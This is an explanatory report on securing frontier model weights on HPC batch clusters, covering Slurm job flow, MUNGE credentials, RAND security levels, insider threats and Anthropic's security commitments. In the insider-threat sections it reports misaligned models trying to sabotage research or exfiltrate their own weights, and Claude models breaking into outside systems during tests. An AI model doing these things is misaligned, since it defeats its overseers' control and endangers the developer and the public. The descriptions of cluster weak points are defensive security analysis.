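# Does the cooperative-user trust model of HPC clusters suit the protection of frontier model weights?

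## What is a batch cluster, and what does it trust its users with?

High-performance computing (HPC) means running large computations on many connected machines at once. Weather services, physics laboratories and universities have done it for decades. Most of them share their machines among many people with a batch scheduler, software that queues users' programs and assigns them machines. The most common is Slurm, an open-source program for Linux. The machines, the scheduler and the shared storage together make up a batch cluster.

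Slurm and similar schedulers were developed on research supercomputers, where people run code they wrote and the operators trust them not to attack one another. Some developers of frontier AI models (the most capable models of their time) now use the same software for parts of their training. Their clusters hold weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies the weights can run the model. The level of trust that suited a physics department may not suit clusters that hold something so valuable.

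### One job, from sign-in to saved file

A researcher might want 64 machines for two days. Each machine in the cluster is called a node. Users sign in on login nodes, and their programs run on compute nodes. Adamson's *HPC Cybersecurity Best Practices* tells users at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States that signing in requires two-factor authentication. The researcher edits and compiles her code on a login node, which she shares with other users. She also writes a short script that states how many compute nodes she wants, for how long, and which commands to run on them. The program and this request together are called a job.

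She submits the script with a single command, which sends the request to Slurm's controller, a program named slurmctld. The *Job Launch Design Guide* from SchedMD, the company that develops Slurm, describes what happens next. The controller first checks that the request is valid for this user. Nodes belong to partitions, which work as separate queues with their own limits on job size, running time and who can use them, so she has to name a partition that admits her. If her job has the highest priority, the controller immediately looks for suitable nodes, taking into account how the network connects them. If it doesn't, the controller checks that the cluster could satisfy the request at some point and puts the job in the queue. Either way, she gets a job number almost immediately and can log out. The standard checks cover whether she is entitled to the machines, not what her program does,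 although a site can add plugins that impose its own rules on requests.

Every compute node runs a second Slurm program, the node daemon slurmd (a daemon runs permanently in the background). SchedMD compares it to a remote shell because it waits for work, executes it, returns a status and waits for more. When 64 nodes become free, the daemon on the first of them starts the researcher's script. The script requests permission from the controller to start tasks in parallel, and the controller returns a digitally signed credential that lists the nodes she may use. The daemon on the first node checks the signature and forwards the launch request to the other 63. On each node, a helper process sets up communication between the tasks, changes its user ID to the researcher's and starts her program.

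From then on, Linux gives the program only her rights. The daemon that launched it must run as root, the unrestricted administrator account on a Linux machine, because it starts and manages jobs for every user, as SchedMD's *Quick Start Administrator Guide* explains.

The program reads its data from a parallel file system and writes its results there. This is shared storage that every node can read and write at high speed, and Lustre is a widely used example. *High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), a guide issued by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as SP 800-223, puts the speed of such systems at up to terabytes per second. Each node loads client software into its operating system, which lets it use the storage much like a local directory. When the job ends, the node daemons kill any processes it left behind. A third Slurm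 program, the accounting database daemon slurmdbd, can record who used which machines and for how long. The researcher then reads her results from the login node, or copies them out through a node that the site reserves for data transfer.

Messages between these machines need proof of who sent them. By default Slurm gets it from MUNGE, an authentication service from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory that runs a small service on each machine. When the researcher submits her job, her command requests a credential from the local service. The service looks up the user and group number of the requesting process, encrypts them with a secret key, adds an expiry time and returns the result as a string of text. The machine that receives the string passes it to its own MUNGE service, which decrypts it with the same key and reports whose process made the request. The user needs no further password,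 but the login nodes, the controller and every compute node must all hold the same key. SchedMD warns that users with root on a machine that submits jobs could read the key and run jobs as root on the cluster. Slurm has had a built-in alternative to MUNGE since version 23.11, but according to SchedMD's *Authentication Plugins*, it also uses one secret that all hosts share.

### The four zones of a cluster

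NIST set up a working group on HPC security in 2016, and the group's activity picked up after a spate of attacks on European supercomputers, according to Dark Reading's *Security Is a Second-Class Citizen in High-Performance Computing* (2022). SP 800-223 came out of this effort. Its authors include staff of Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and Sandia national laboratories, the Defense Department's supercomputing programme, Amazon and several universities, so it is a fair guide to how operators themselves see their machines. They offer it as a conceptual guide and not as a checklist. It divides a cluster into four zones:

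- The access zone holds the login nodes, the data transfer nodes and any web portals. It is the only zone with a direct connection to outside networks.
- The management zone holds the scheduler's controller, the configuration of every other machine, the identity services and the logs. Ordinary users reach it only through specific commands, such as the one that submits a job. Administrators pass through extra controls to get in.
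- The high-performance computing zone holds the compute nodes and the fast networks between them.
- The data storage zone holds the parallel file systems and the slower storage that keeps data for years or decades.

The researcher's job started in the access zone, waited in the management zone, ran in the computing zone and left its results in the storage zone. The clearest internal barrier is the one around the management zone. The barrier between computing and storage is much weaker, and Guo and colleagues write that sites cannot effectively separate storage from the machines it serves in terms of administrative privilege. The zones also don't separate two users whose jobs run in the same zone.

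### What operators assume about the people they admit

The cooperative-user trust model is the assumption that people admitted to a cluster will not attack one another or the system, so internal barriers can be light. Operators say something close to this in their own documents. Texas Tech University's *Security and Privacy* explains that thousands of researchers share one cluster, whose security depends on the staff's daily work and on a few habits they ask of every user. Adamson tells Oak Ridge's users to think of the facility as the sheriffs and of themselves as deputies. The facility manages the firewall, account authorisation and the scheduler's policy, while users are responsible for the correctness of their code and for access to their projects. This arrangement works only if users cooperate. The trust model can be divided into five assumptions.

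Users may run any code they compile. Guo and colleagues describe people who regularly modify and recompile their software to make it faster, fix bugs or keep up with changes in the underlying system. *HPC with Enhanced User Separation* (Prout, Reuther and colleagues, 2024), from the supercomputing centre at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, says that "every HPC user is a software developer", though usually one whose expertise lies elsewhere. Much of what they run is a buggy first draft with no security. They also run a great deal of other people's code; the NIST guide mentions one data-mining package with 150 software dependencies. A company can limit its staff to approved applications, but a research cluster that did so would lose most of its purpose. Getting one's own code to run on the target is often the hardest step in a break-in, and anyone with an account on a batch cluster, including a stolen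 one, can already do it.

File permissions and the operating system's enforcement of privileges are often the only boundaries between users, Guo and colleagues write. Every file on a Linux system has an owner, a group, and settings that determine whether the owner, the group and everyone else may read, change or execute it. The owner controls these settings, so a careless owner can open a directory to the whole cluster. Prout and colleagues report that users can see one another's running processes by default, and that most schedulers also show them one another's jobs. A job's name, command line and directory path may all reveal private information. Operators can change these defaults. The scheduler uses high privileges to act on users' behalf, so an attacker who subverts it can gain more rights than they were granted, which is called privilege escalation.

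Storage relies on each node to enforce those permissions. When a program asks for a file, the operating system of the node it runs on usually decides whether the user may have it. Guo and colleagues warn that a rogue machine that manages to mount the file system "will have complete control of all file system data", and may be able to gain privileges in other zones as well. Lustre's designers recognised early, in Lustre Wiki's *Architecture Security*, that client machines "carry important obligations for trust", although operators control them much less tightly than the storage servers. The problem remains in Google Cloud's newer, managed version of Lustre. Its *IP-based access control* page describes the service's access checks as "best effort" and tells customers to let only trusted machines reach the storage. Lustre can protect against nodes that pretend to be someone else, and against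 root on a client acting as root on the file system, but Lustre Wiki's *Setting up Lustre Security* lists both protections as features that a site has to configure.

A legitimate node controlled by an attacker is as dangerous as a rogue one, which is why the guide warns that root on a compute node "may be equivalent to" root on every system in the HPC zones. Through the mechanisms described above, someone with root on a node can take on any user's identity, and storage that relies on the node to identify users will then hand over that user's files. They can also read the node's copy of the MUNGE key and produce credentials in anyone's name. Guo and colleagues add that the equivalence depends on configuration, so it results from the way many sites run their clusters and is not inevitable.

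HPC systems have traditionally given users unrestricted use of the internal network and left each application to secure its own connections, according to *Enhancing HPC Security with a User-Based Firewall* (Prout, Arcand and colleagues, 2016). Few applications do so. MPI, the standard method by which parallel programs exchange messages, neither encrypts the data nor authenticates the processes at the other end, and attempts to add security to it have not been widely adopted. Guo and colleagues point out that when one user opens a network port on a shared login node, other users can potentially use it. They also note that nodes often read and write one another's memory directly for speed, which may bypass the operating system's kernel and its protections. They recommend several separate physical networks. This keeps ordinary users off the management network, but different users' jobs still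 share the fast network between the compute nodes. Slurm does not stop a user from logging in to a compute node where someone else's job is running unless the site installs an additional module, as SchedMD notes.

The trust model relies on administrators being honest. From the management zone they can reconfigure any node, install an operating system on it remotely and read the logs of the entire cluster. Encrypting the whole file system neither keeps them out nor separates users from one another. Guo and colleagues explain that encryption with separate keys for each user or group would shut out even a system administrator, and they highly recommend it "when possible". They count malicious insiders (people with legitimate access who misuse it) among the threats, but give them one short paragraph. Some sites keep a record of what administrators do. Dark Reading reported that Reuther told a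 2022 conference panel that MIT had ended direct root access and made its engineers issue privileged commands through a tool that logs them. Such a log helps to identify a culprit afterwards, but would not by itself prevent a theft.

These sources are less independent of one another than they look, because Prout, Reuther and Adamson all co-wrote the NIST guide. However, an earlier group at a different institution came to much the same view. In *Defining a Comprehensive Threat Model for High Performance Computational Clusters*, Mogilevsky, Lee and Yurcik drew on their experience at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois in about 2005. They found that clusters concentrated their security at the edge, and that many had "a very soft, unprotected inside". An attacker who broke in through a single node then met very few limits.

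### Why open science could live with this

Operators built clusters this way under two constraints, described in *Cybersecurity for HPC Systems* (Peisert, 2016), a talk by a security researcher at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The first is performance, both in computation and in moving data. The second is openness. Many of the machines that the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy's science programme pay for serve international collaborations, so their operators cannot simply cut them off from the internet. Peisert's claim about openness covers these and similar machines, not military or commercial clusters, so a developer of frontier models cannot use it to justify building a cluster the same way.

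Performance matters more on a supercomputer than in an office because the buyer paid for speed. Prout and colleagues give the example of Spectre and Meltdown, two hardware flaws whose software fixes slowed systems by 15 to 40 per cent. On a cluster of a thousand nodes, a 15 per cent loss is equivalent to switching off 150 of them. Some industries refused to accept such losses, and operating systems added options to disable the fixes. The same preference for performance led HPC sites to avoid using several layers of defence against the same attack, since each layer slows the system. It also affected contracts. Dark Reading reported that some administrators at the 2022 conference complained that adding their own security measures would breach their agreements with the vendor.

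A thief may gain little by stealing research data. Most researchers run computations to produce a plot for a presentation or a paragraph in a report, as Prout and colleagues observe. The output of a climate simulation, for example, is in many cases something its owners were about to publish. Its theft does real but limited harm, and the attacker may well want the computing time more than the data. A centre that expects this kind of theft can sensibly focus on keeping outsiders off the machine. Confidentiality still mattered, and Peisert lists data leakage as a threat "even in 'open science'", but centres had to weigh it against the danger of wasted machine time and corrupted results.

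The appeal to shared goals is the weakest part of the case, because a large cluster hosts many projects at once. Researchers on the same project do share a goal, and at Oak Ridge a committee approves each project's scope of work before anyone computes. But Prout and colleagues point out that a supercomputer's users often come from several organisations with different rules and goals, whereas a company's staff answer to one set. They conclude that some of the old compromises are no longer acceptable, because more kinds of people use these machines and concern about insiders has grown. They have spent years building the alternative, so they have reason to favour this conclusion, but the trend they describe is hard to dispute.

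### Clusters that never worked on trust

The cooperative model was never universal. Peisert's list of uses of American supercomputers includes cryptanalysis and nuclear stockpile safety. According to Dark Reading, government agencies with top-secret data disconnect their systems from outside networks and admit only people with a clearance. The same article describes the Defense Department's approach as a "walled garden", in which it segments users, workloads and machines into a border area and monitors all communication.

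For medical data, Peisert outlines a design for computing under US health-privacy law in which all outside traffic passes through a few heavily monitored machines, neither storage nor compute nodes connect directly to the internet, and sensitive traffic is encrypted. In a recent case, *Multi-tenant Kubernetes Use Cases for AI, Secure Computing and Data Services* (Haus, 2026) describes a Trusted Research Environment for medical and health sciences on Isambard-AI, a British national supercomputer. The environment runs on Kubernetes, an open-source system for running packaged programs across many machines. Haus regards a traditional batch system with a single tenant as too inflexible for such work.

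Suspicion of authorised users also predates AI. Mogilevsky and colleagues included disgruntled employees and dishonest users among the attackers they considered, although the dishonest user they had in mind wanted extra computing time at other people's expense. *A Security Architecture for High Performance Computing Facilities* (2006) treats both outsiders and authorised users from other projects as threats to a customer's intellectual property. Lincoln Laboratory has explored trade-offs between security and performance on its own clusters for more than two decades. Keeping users apart has several established names, including "need-to-know separation".

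Air gaps and clearances count somewhat less against the picture of a trusting field than they first appear to. An air gap keeps outsiders away and a clearance changes who gets in, but neither limits what one cleared user can do to another. Prout and colleagues found that earlier systems that enforced separation regardless of a file owner's wishes sorted machines into coarse zones, left permissions inside each zone alone, and did not scale to thousands of users and projects. Only niche sites adopted these systems, and one commercial product of this type, a secure storage appliance from Seagate, is no longer on sale. Many restricted clusters therefore probably had strong protection against outsiders but kept something close to the cooperative model among vetted users. This is an inference, and there is little public evidence about how classified clusters work inside.

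### What a training run puts on the cluster

The weights of a model are a very long list of numbers. During training they sit in the memory of the graphics processors on the compute nodes, usually split across many machines, and the training program repeatedly adjusts them. A machine failure could wipe out weeks of training, so the program saves checkpoints at intervals from which the run can resume. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights and of the training state, which includes the running statistics that guide the next adjustment and the run's position in its data. A weight-bearing run is a training run whose machines or storage hold the weights of a frontier model.

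A model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes at two bytes per weight. A full checkpoint can be several times larger because it includes the training state, but a thief who only wants to run the model doesn't need that state. Guo and colleagues note that HPC file systems often hold petabytes. Two terabytes is one five-hundredth of a petabyte, so a file of that size does not stand out on storage built for simulation output.

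Copies also accumulate in several places. Some clusters place a fast buffer between memory and the parallel file system, partly so that programs can write checkpoints more quickly, and that buffer may sit inside the compute node. The checkpoint then moves to the parallel file system, and perhaps on to slower storage that keeps it for years. After a job ends, its data can remain in the memory of the node and its graphics processors. Guo and colleagues highly recommend that operators clean the nodes between users for this reason, but warn that operators must balance cleaning against keeping the machines busy.

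Unless the developer has added further protection, a checkpoint on a traditionally run cluster has the same safeguards as a climate scientist's output: an owner, a group and a set of permissions that each node enforces. The consequences of a failure are very different, because a stolen checkpoint works as well for the thief as for the developer, and the developer can't revoke it the way it could a stolen password.

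## Whom must frontier developers keep the weights from?

How much protection a checkpoint needs depends on who might try to take it. The American policy research organisation RAND built a scale for this in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), and at least one frontier developer and an industry task force now use its terms. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies, six government security specialists and two specialists in insider threats. They concentrated on weights because a thief who has them needs little else to run the model. The other requirements are computing power, which they estimated to cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (short pieces of text), and knowledge of the model's architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights.

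### Five classes of attacker

RAND sorts attacks into five classes, OC1 to OC5 (for "operational capacity"), by the resources behind them. Attackers in each class can do everything that attackers in lower classes can.

- OC1 covers hobbyist hackers and untargeted mass attacks.
- OC2 covers skilled individual hackers, and capable groups when the target is a low priority for them.
- OC3 covers well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees.
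- OC4 covers the standard operations of leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, which the top states can mount more than 100 times a year.
- OC5 covers the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

The five security levels, SL1 to SL5, match these classes, so an SL3 system can likely thwart OC3 attackers. The definition of SL5 is weaker, requiring only that one "could plausibly" claim that the system would thwart most OC5 operations.

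RAND groups criminal gangs and employees together in OC3 because it judged that defending against each takes a similar investment, although the measures only partly overlap. SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A developer that wants protection from its own staff therefore needs at least SL3.

### Thirty-eight ways to the weights

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or methods that bring an attacker closer to the weights, in nine categories. There is evidence that attackers have used the vast majority of them. The most familiar categories are digital: running unauthorised code, stealing or cracking credentials, breaking the access control system, and bypassing the main defences, for example through a forgotten copy with weaker protection. Attackers may also tap networks, cross air gaps, or gain physical access to the machines by means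 ranging from a planted device to a military takeover. Supply-chain attacks come through vendors or third-party code. Methods specific to AI include reconstructing a model from its answers. Human intelligence covers bribery, extortion, planting an agent among job candidates, and pressuring the organisation itself, for instance through an investor.

Experts scored how feasible each vector was for each class, from 1 to 5, assuming that the victim was an average technology company with SL1 protection. Eight vectors are probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. The scores are rough averages of opinion. The experts agreed fairly well about digital attacks and weaker attackers, and much less about physical access, espionage and states, though they generally shared a concern about insiders. RAND suspects that the scores are, if anything, too low, because several national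 security experts said that most of the major state operations they knew of had never become public.

Each category is a separate way to reach the weights, so spending more to block one does not make up for a gap in another. Even a flawless scheduler would not stop attacks through bribery, physical access or the supply chain.

### What the upper levels ask for

An ordinary batch cluster has difficulty meeting RAND's requirements as early as SL2. That level requires strong encryption for stored weights, with the keys in a dedicated management system, and forbids copies that turn the weights into "an arbitrary file on an arbitrary file system". An unencrypted checkpoint on a parallel file system is very close to that description.

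From SL3 upwards the benchmarks also deal with insiders. Each level includes the measures of those below it.

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the weights | A few centrally managed locations; staff cannot make their own copies | Only in setups physically separate from the outside world, with defined connections | Only in a completely isolated network or in specialised tamper-proof hardware |
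| Data leaving | For users who run their own code, under about 1% of the weights' size per year | Hardware limit on every connection, about 5% of the weights' size per year in total | At most 50 GB a month from the isolated network |
| People | 100 with output-limited access, 50 with direct access on an isolated network, 20 able to make copies | No one person or pair can reach the machines without further approval | Nobody works with the system alone |
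| Independent layers of defence | 2 | 4 | 8 |

SL3's central rule is that even authorised users cannot simply read the weights. RAND offers three ways to arrange this. Researchers can work through interfaces that the security team has checked, such as one that accepts text and returns only the model's answer. They can run any code they like in an environment that limits how much data can leave. Or they can work freely on an isolated network, in a room where nobody may carry storage devices in or out. Many existing workflows, including popular debugging tools, fit none of these because they give full access to the weights.

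The second option matters most for a batch cluster, since it permits arbitrary code. SL3 does not rule out a batch scheduler if something outside the scheduler limits the output. RAND suggests a quota of 1 GB per researcher per month and a cap on the number of accounts, such as 50. It also advises developers to assume that a thief will compress the weights to four bits each, which would shrink a model with a trillion weights from two terabytes to half a terabyte. One researcher would need about 42 years to extract it within the quota, but 50 working together would need ten months. Their combined quotas would also far exceed the suggested ceiling of 1 per cent a year, so for a model of this size the developer would have to enforce the ceiling on total output rather than rely on individual quotas.

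Other SL3 measures make it harder for any one person to act alone. Nobody has persistent access to the weights. At least two people approve each change to sensitive code, and several people, including a senior executive, approve each full copy. Staff with access go through extensive screening every six months.

At SL4, RAND no longer trusts software assurances or general-purpose hardware at the points on which security depends, which would include the scheduler if the protection of the weights relied on it. The benchmark calls for confidential computing, which uses hardware to hide data in use from the machine's operator, and for logs that nobody can edit. It also calls for a delay of at least 24 hours before changes to the code that handles the weights take effect, to give colleagues time to notice malicious ones. People with direct access are subject to a programme comparable to the one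 the US military uses for staff who handle nuclear weapons. At SL5, RAND expects training itself to happen on a completely isolated network.

Experts disagreed sharply about two of these measures. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND also describes a "heated debate" over output limits, which some saw as very useful and nearly painless and others as both ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. The figures in the table are therefore best read as a considered compromise rather than as measured thresholds.

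### Four actors inside the cluster

RAND classifies attackers by their resources. On a cluster, an attacker's position matters just as much, because even a state with a billion dollars may act through one researcher's login. There are four positions to distinguish.

A compromised account is a legitimate user's account that someone else operates. Its owner is honest and may notice and report the intrusion. The intruder starts with the owner's access rights but has to find out where the checkpoints are, and monitoring may detect behavior unlike the owner's. Stronger sign-in helps prevent these intrusions, and an administrator who learns of one can close the account.

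A dishonest researcher misuses her own legitimate access, so she passes every sign-in check. She knows where the checkpoints are and may have good reasons to open them, so a theft can look much like ordinary work. Her motive may be money, ideology or grievance, but RAND points out that people can also help an adversary without knowing it, for instance when someone pays them to try out a "demo product". How much she can steal depends on how much any researcher can read and take out of the cluster.

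A dishonest or coerced administrator can do more, because root access often lets them change the controls and the logs. Screening may not protect against coercion, because an honest person can pass it and later have their family threatened. RAND believes states can use imprisonment or violence against relatives as leverage, and adds that even minor criminals can threaten an employee at home. Two-person rules help, but only if the administrator cannot switch them off.

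AI agents with access to the cluster are the newest of the four. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for the highest security level from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from AI developers. It warns that misaligned or compromised models "may attempt to sabotage research or exfiltrate themselves" and treats them as a distinct form of insider threat. A model exfiltrates itself by copying its own weights to a machine outside the developer's control. According to the draft, the defences against such models overlap substantially with those against states, but this first version contains no measures specific to misaligned AI.

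AI agents fit the human categories only loosely. An agent hijacked by an outsider resembles a compromised account, one with aims of its own resembles a dishonest researcher, and one that maintains the infrastructure may hold an administrator's rights. But background checks and the threat of prosecution have no obvious equivalent for agents, and many copies of an agent can run at once.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists "our own models hacking out of Anthropic systems" as a risk alongside the theft of weights. The company published it in August, after its Claude models broke into outside systems during tests. It adds that Anthropic now uses agents internally at a scale that traditional access controls were not designed for. The same month, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low",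 according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog rud.is about the security content of the company's latest risk assessment.

RAND notes that reducing the risk from insiders also reduces the risk from outsiders who pose as them. A cluster that can withstand a dishonest researcher will probably withstand most uses of a researcher's stolen account. Stronger sign-in checks make accounts harder to steal, but they don't stop a dishonest researcher from misusing her own.

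### Which insiders do Anthropic's commitments cover?

Anthropic publishes its security commitments in a voluntary policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original 2023 policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and the company promised to pause development if it could not put the next level in place in time. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced the move to ASL-3, which includes protection of weights, with the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

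In the same month the company narrowed the security half of that standard. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones (Anthropic, 2026). That version defined a sophisticated insider as someone with persistent access, or the right to request temporary access, to systems that process the weights. On a batch cluster this could describe every researcher whose jobs run on the machines that hold the model. People outside and close to the company have since argued over another group, employees of its cloud partners who can physically reach the machines but have no authorised access to weights.

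The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the reasons. The biological and chemical attacks that ASL-3 addresses would require large numbers of people to have an unguarded model, and they are more likely to get one through a trick that defeats the safeguards for everyone than through theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so theft by insiders adds little to the risk. The other danger that triggered ASL-3, sabotage by AI systems inside the company, generally does not depend on theft.

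This argument is reasonable for the narrow set of harms it considers. It does not cover a state that wants the model for its own research or cyber operations and needs only one copy and one willing employee. It also depends on the number of capable insiders staying small, which depends on how the company runs its clusters.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. In version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections, but the main text does not specify which insiders they cover. No later entry in the change log reverses the 2025 exclusion, so it probably still stands, although Anthropic no longer states it as a current rule.

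Anthropic still places checks on insiders despite the exemption from the standard. In plans from October 2024 that it called non-binding, the company intended to remove persistent high-privilege access to weights. An employee who needed access would give a reason, confirm the request with a hardware key, get a colleague's approval and receive the minimum rights for a limited time. Researchers' tools would work without direct access to weights. By August 2026, Anthropic reported that it had reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data, and that its computing clusters now blocked outbound traffic by default. These measures would hinder a dishonest researcher as well as an outsider, but the exemption means that the company does not promise they would be enough to stop the researcher.

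Anthropic asks for much more in its recommendations to the industry. It believes that once AI can automate the work of AI researchers, a developer should have security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". Even malicious insiders with the highest access should then be unable to use the models to cause a catastrophe, and controls should bind everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations alone. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

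These are one company's terms. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta set their own, and may draw the line around insiders elsewhere.

### What level have developers reached?

In 2024, many of RAND's experts believed that many organisations, not only AI developers, had already put many of the lower-level measures in place. The researchers wrote that achieving the highest level, SL5, was "currently not possible." In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force still described SL5 as a goal for 2028 or 2029.

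Anthropic's own account is more favourable but less exact. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, Anthropic (2026) hoped and expected to remain "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", but it did not attach a RAND level to this. A company could fully meet the May 2025 version of ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3, because SL3 includes protection against insiders and Anthropic removed the most capable insiders from ASL-3.

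Anthropic says its security team concluded in early April 2026 that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. Most teams had met its criteria for returning to their usual work by early summer.

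Then, in October, the company reported progress on far stricter arrangements. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) describes prototype environments for working without any outside network connection, and a plan to run models in isolated environments "in the near future". Since Anthropic was still planning this, it had not reached SL5, and probably not SL4 either. All of these assessments come from developers or from people who want higher security, so an outside audit could find security stronger or weaker than they suggest.

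### Is SL5 necessary, and could anyone reach it?

The case for SL5 depends on what future models will be able to do. Thiergart and colleagues consider a developer close to automating its own research. Such a company would earn more from using its best model internally than selling access, and a rival state would have a strong reason to steal it. They assume an attack comparable to one by 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, who spend years and up to $1 billion on the operation and can use access their state has built up over decades.

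Anthropic recommends only about SL4 for much the same stage of development, although it wants protection even from teams that "top-tier states" support. By RAND's definitions, an SL4 system would withstand a state's standard operations but not its top-priority ones. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether a state would make one company's weights a top priority. Anthropic also would not count an actor bound by a credible safety regime as a threat, so an international agreement could lower the level of security that developers need.

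The experts RAND consulted disagreed about what the top security levels would achieve. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker. Others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation, in which case SL5 would be expensive and add little protection. The most controversial measures were those that would most harm productivity and collaboration.

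Developers also face practical obstacles. RAND did not believe that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could defend an internet-connected system against a determined state, and expected developers to need help from the national security community. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government involvement. They also concede that their limits on data leaving weight enclaves, the most protected areas, might make training one model across several sites infeasible.

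In May 2026, Anthropic was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. But by October it had built prototypes, listed the controls it would need and begun to put them into production. It had concentrated on measuring the loss of productivity and had mostly left out the matching physical security. This is good evidence that some of the work can be done on isolated networks, but much weaker evidence that a whole company could operate that way.

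The Task Force's support for SL5 does not independently confirm RAND's view. Its draft takes the level from RAND, and the acknowledgements in both documents list some of the same advisers, including Jason Clinton of Anthropic and Phil Venables, formerly of Google Cloud. The draft's acknowledgements also list OpenAI's head of security, though the Task Force says that contributors do not necessarily endorse the contents.

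Timing may be a bigger problem than feasibility. Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, at least a year before the Task Force's target date. The Task Force wants developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, rather than adopt it now. That requires early decisions about buildings and processors. Thiergart and colleagues warn that new hardware security features take years to develop and that developers cannot add them at short notice. A developer that builds a cluster without these features cannot add them later by changing the scheduler.

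## Which frontier developers train on batch schedulers, and why?

Developers rarely publish which scheduler they use. In the most direct account, Cherney and Nellis of Reuters reported in April 2026 that Meta, the French developer Mistral and Anthropic use Slurm for "some specific tasks, including elements of AI training". A spokesperson told them that OpenAI uses another method based on technology from Google. Meta, Mistral and Anthropic did not respond to requests for comment, so it is unclear how large these tasks are and whether the machines involved hold frontier weights. Reuters did not report what Google DeepMind or xAI use.

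### Slurm or Kubernetes at Anthropic?

Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who has worked at Microsoft, considers it a myth that AI developers use Kubernetes while supercomputing centres use Slurm, because some AI developers use Slurm. He lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft AI among the developers that train on Kubernetes. This fits the Reuters report on OpenAI, since Kubernetes grew out of Google's practice, but appears to contradict the report on Anthropic.

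Anthropic's own job notices support Lockwood. *Senior Staff+ Software Engineer, Kubernetes Platform* describes hundreds of thousands of nodes across several cloud providers, all on Kubernetes, which the company uses to train, study and serve its models. It mentions Slurm only in a list of schedulers with which experience would be useful. *Engineering Manager, Scheduler and Fleet Efficiency* describes the scheduling layer for this fleet as "on the critical path for nearly all of Anthropic's compute".

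Both accounts can be true, because "nearly all" allows for some clusters that run Slurm, and 1 per cent of such a fleet would still be thousands of nodes. Slurm can also run on top of Kubernetes, as it does in SUNK, which the cloud company CoreWeave sells, and in Soperator, an open-source equivalent from its competitor Nebius. Researchers submit jobs to Slurm as usual, while Kubernetes manages the machines underneath. Lockwood describes both products but does not connect Anthropic with either. Anthropic's largest runs probably go through Kubernetes, with Slurm in a minor role, but nobody outside the company can say which parts of training use Slurm.

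In its job notice *Systems Engineer, HPC*, Mistral AI asks for experience with schedulers such as Slurm and says it plans clusters of hundreds to thousands of nodes. In another notice, it asks for "Slurm and/or Kubernetes", so it may use both. Lockwood reports that Black Forest Labs, a smaller developer, trains on Slurm and uses Kubernetes to serve the finished models.

### Meta's research clusters and its largest runs

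Meta has published much more. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik et al., 2024) describes two Slurm clusters with about 16,000 and 8,000 graphics processors (GPUs). The clusters ran 4 million jobs over 11 months. More than 90 per cent of the jobs were smaller than one eight-GPU server. Jobs with 4,000 GPUs made up less than 1 per cent of the total but used 12 per cent of the computing resources.

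Meta trained Llama 1 and Llama 2, its leading models at the time, on its AI Research SuperCluster, which appears to be the Slurm system Kokolis and colleagues studied. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta moved to production clusters for Llama 3 and scheduled the jobs with its own program, MAST. Meta made the switch as its training runs grew, with Llama 3 using up to 16,000 GPUs.

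The runs have since grown much larger. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama 4 trained on more than 100,000 GPUs in several buildings, and that Meta is preparing for models that need millions. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes how a failed job at this scale returns its GPUs to Meta's "private cloud" and requests new ones. This sounds more like MAST or a successor than like Slurm, so the Slurm use that Reuters reported is probably on Meta's research clusters.

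Valuable weights can end up on a Slurm cluster even if the largest jobs run elsewhere, because researchers who fine-tune or evaluate a finished model need a copy of it where they work. Meta had less need to protect the weights of Llama 2 and Llama 3 because it released them for anyone to download. Mistral has also released many of its models. The developers with the clearest public record of using Slurm have thus often trained models whose weights they meant to release, so their choice is weak evidence about whether Slurm is safe for weights that must stay secret.

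### Why training suits a batch scheduler

In most large runs the GPUs work in lockstep. Each one processes its share of the data or model, exchanges results with the others, and waits for all of them to finish before starting the next step. If a job needs 64 nodes and only 63 are available, the 63 can do nothing useful. A batch scheduler suits such jobs because it waits until it can start every node together, which is called gang scheduling. Anthropic's notice for its Kubernetes platform lists custom plugins for gang scheduling among the team's responsibilities, so the company evidently found the standard Kubernetes scheduler insufficient.

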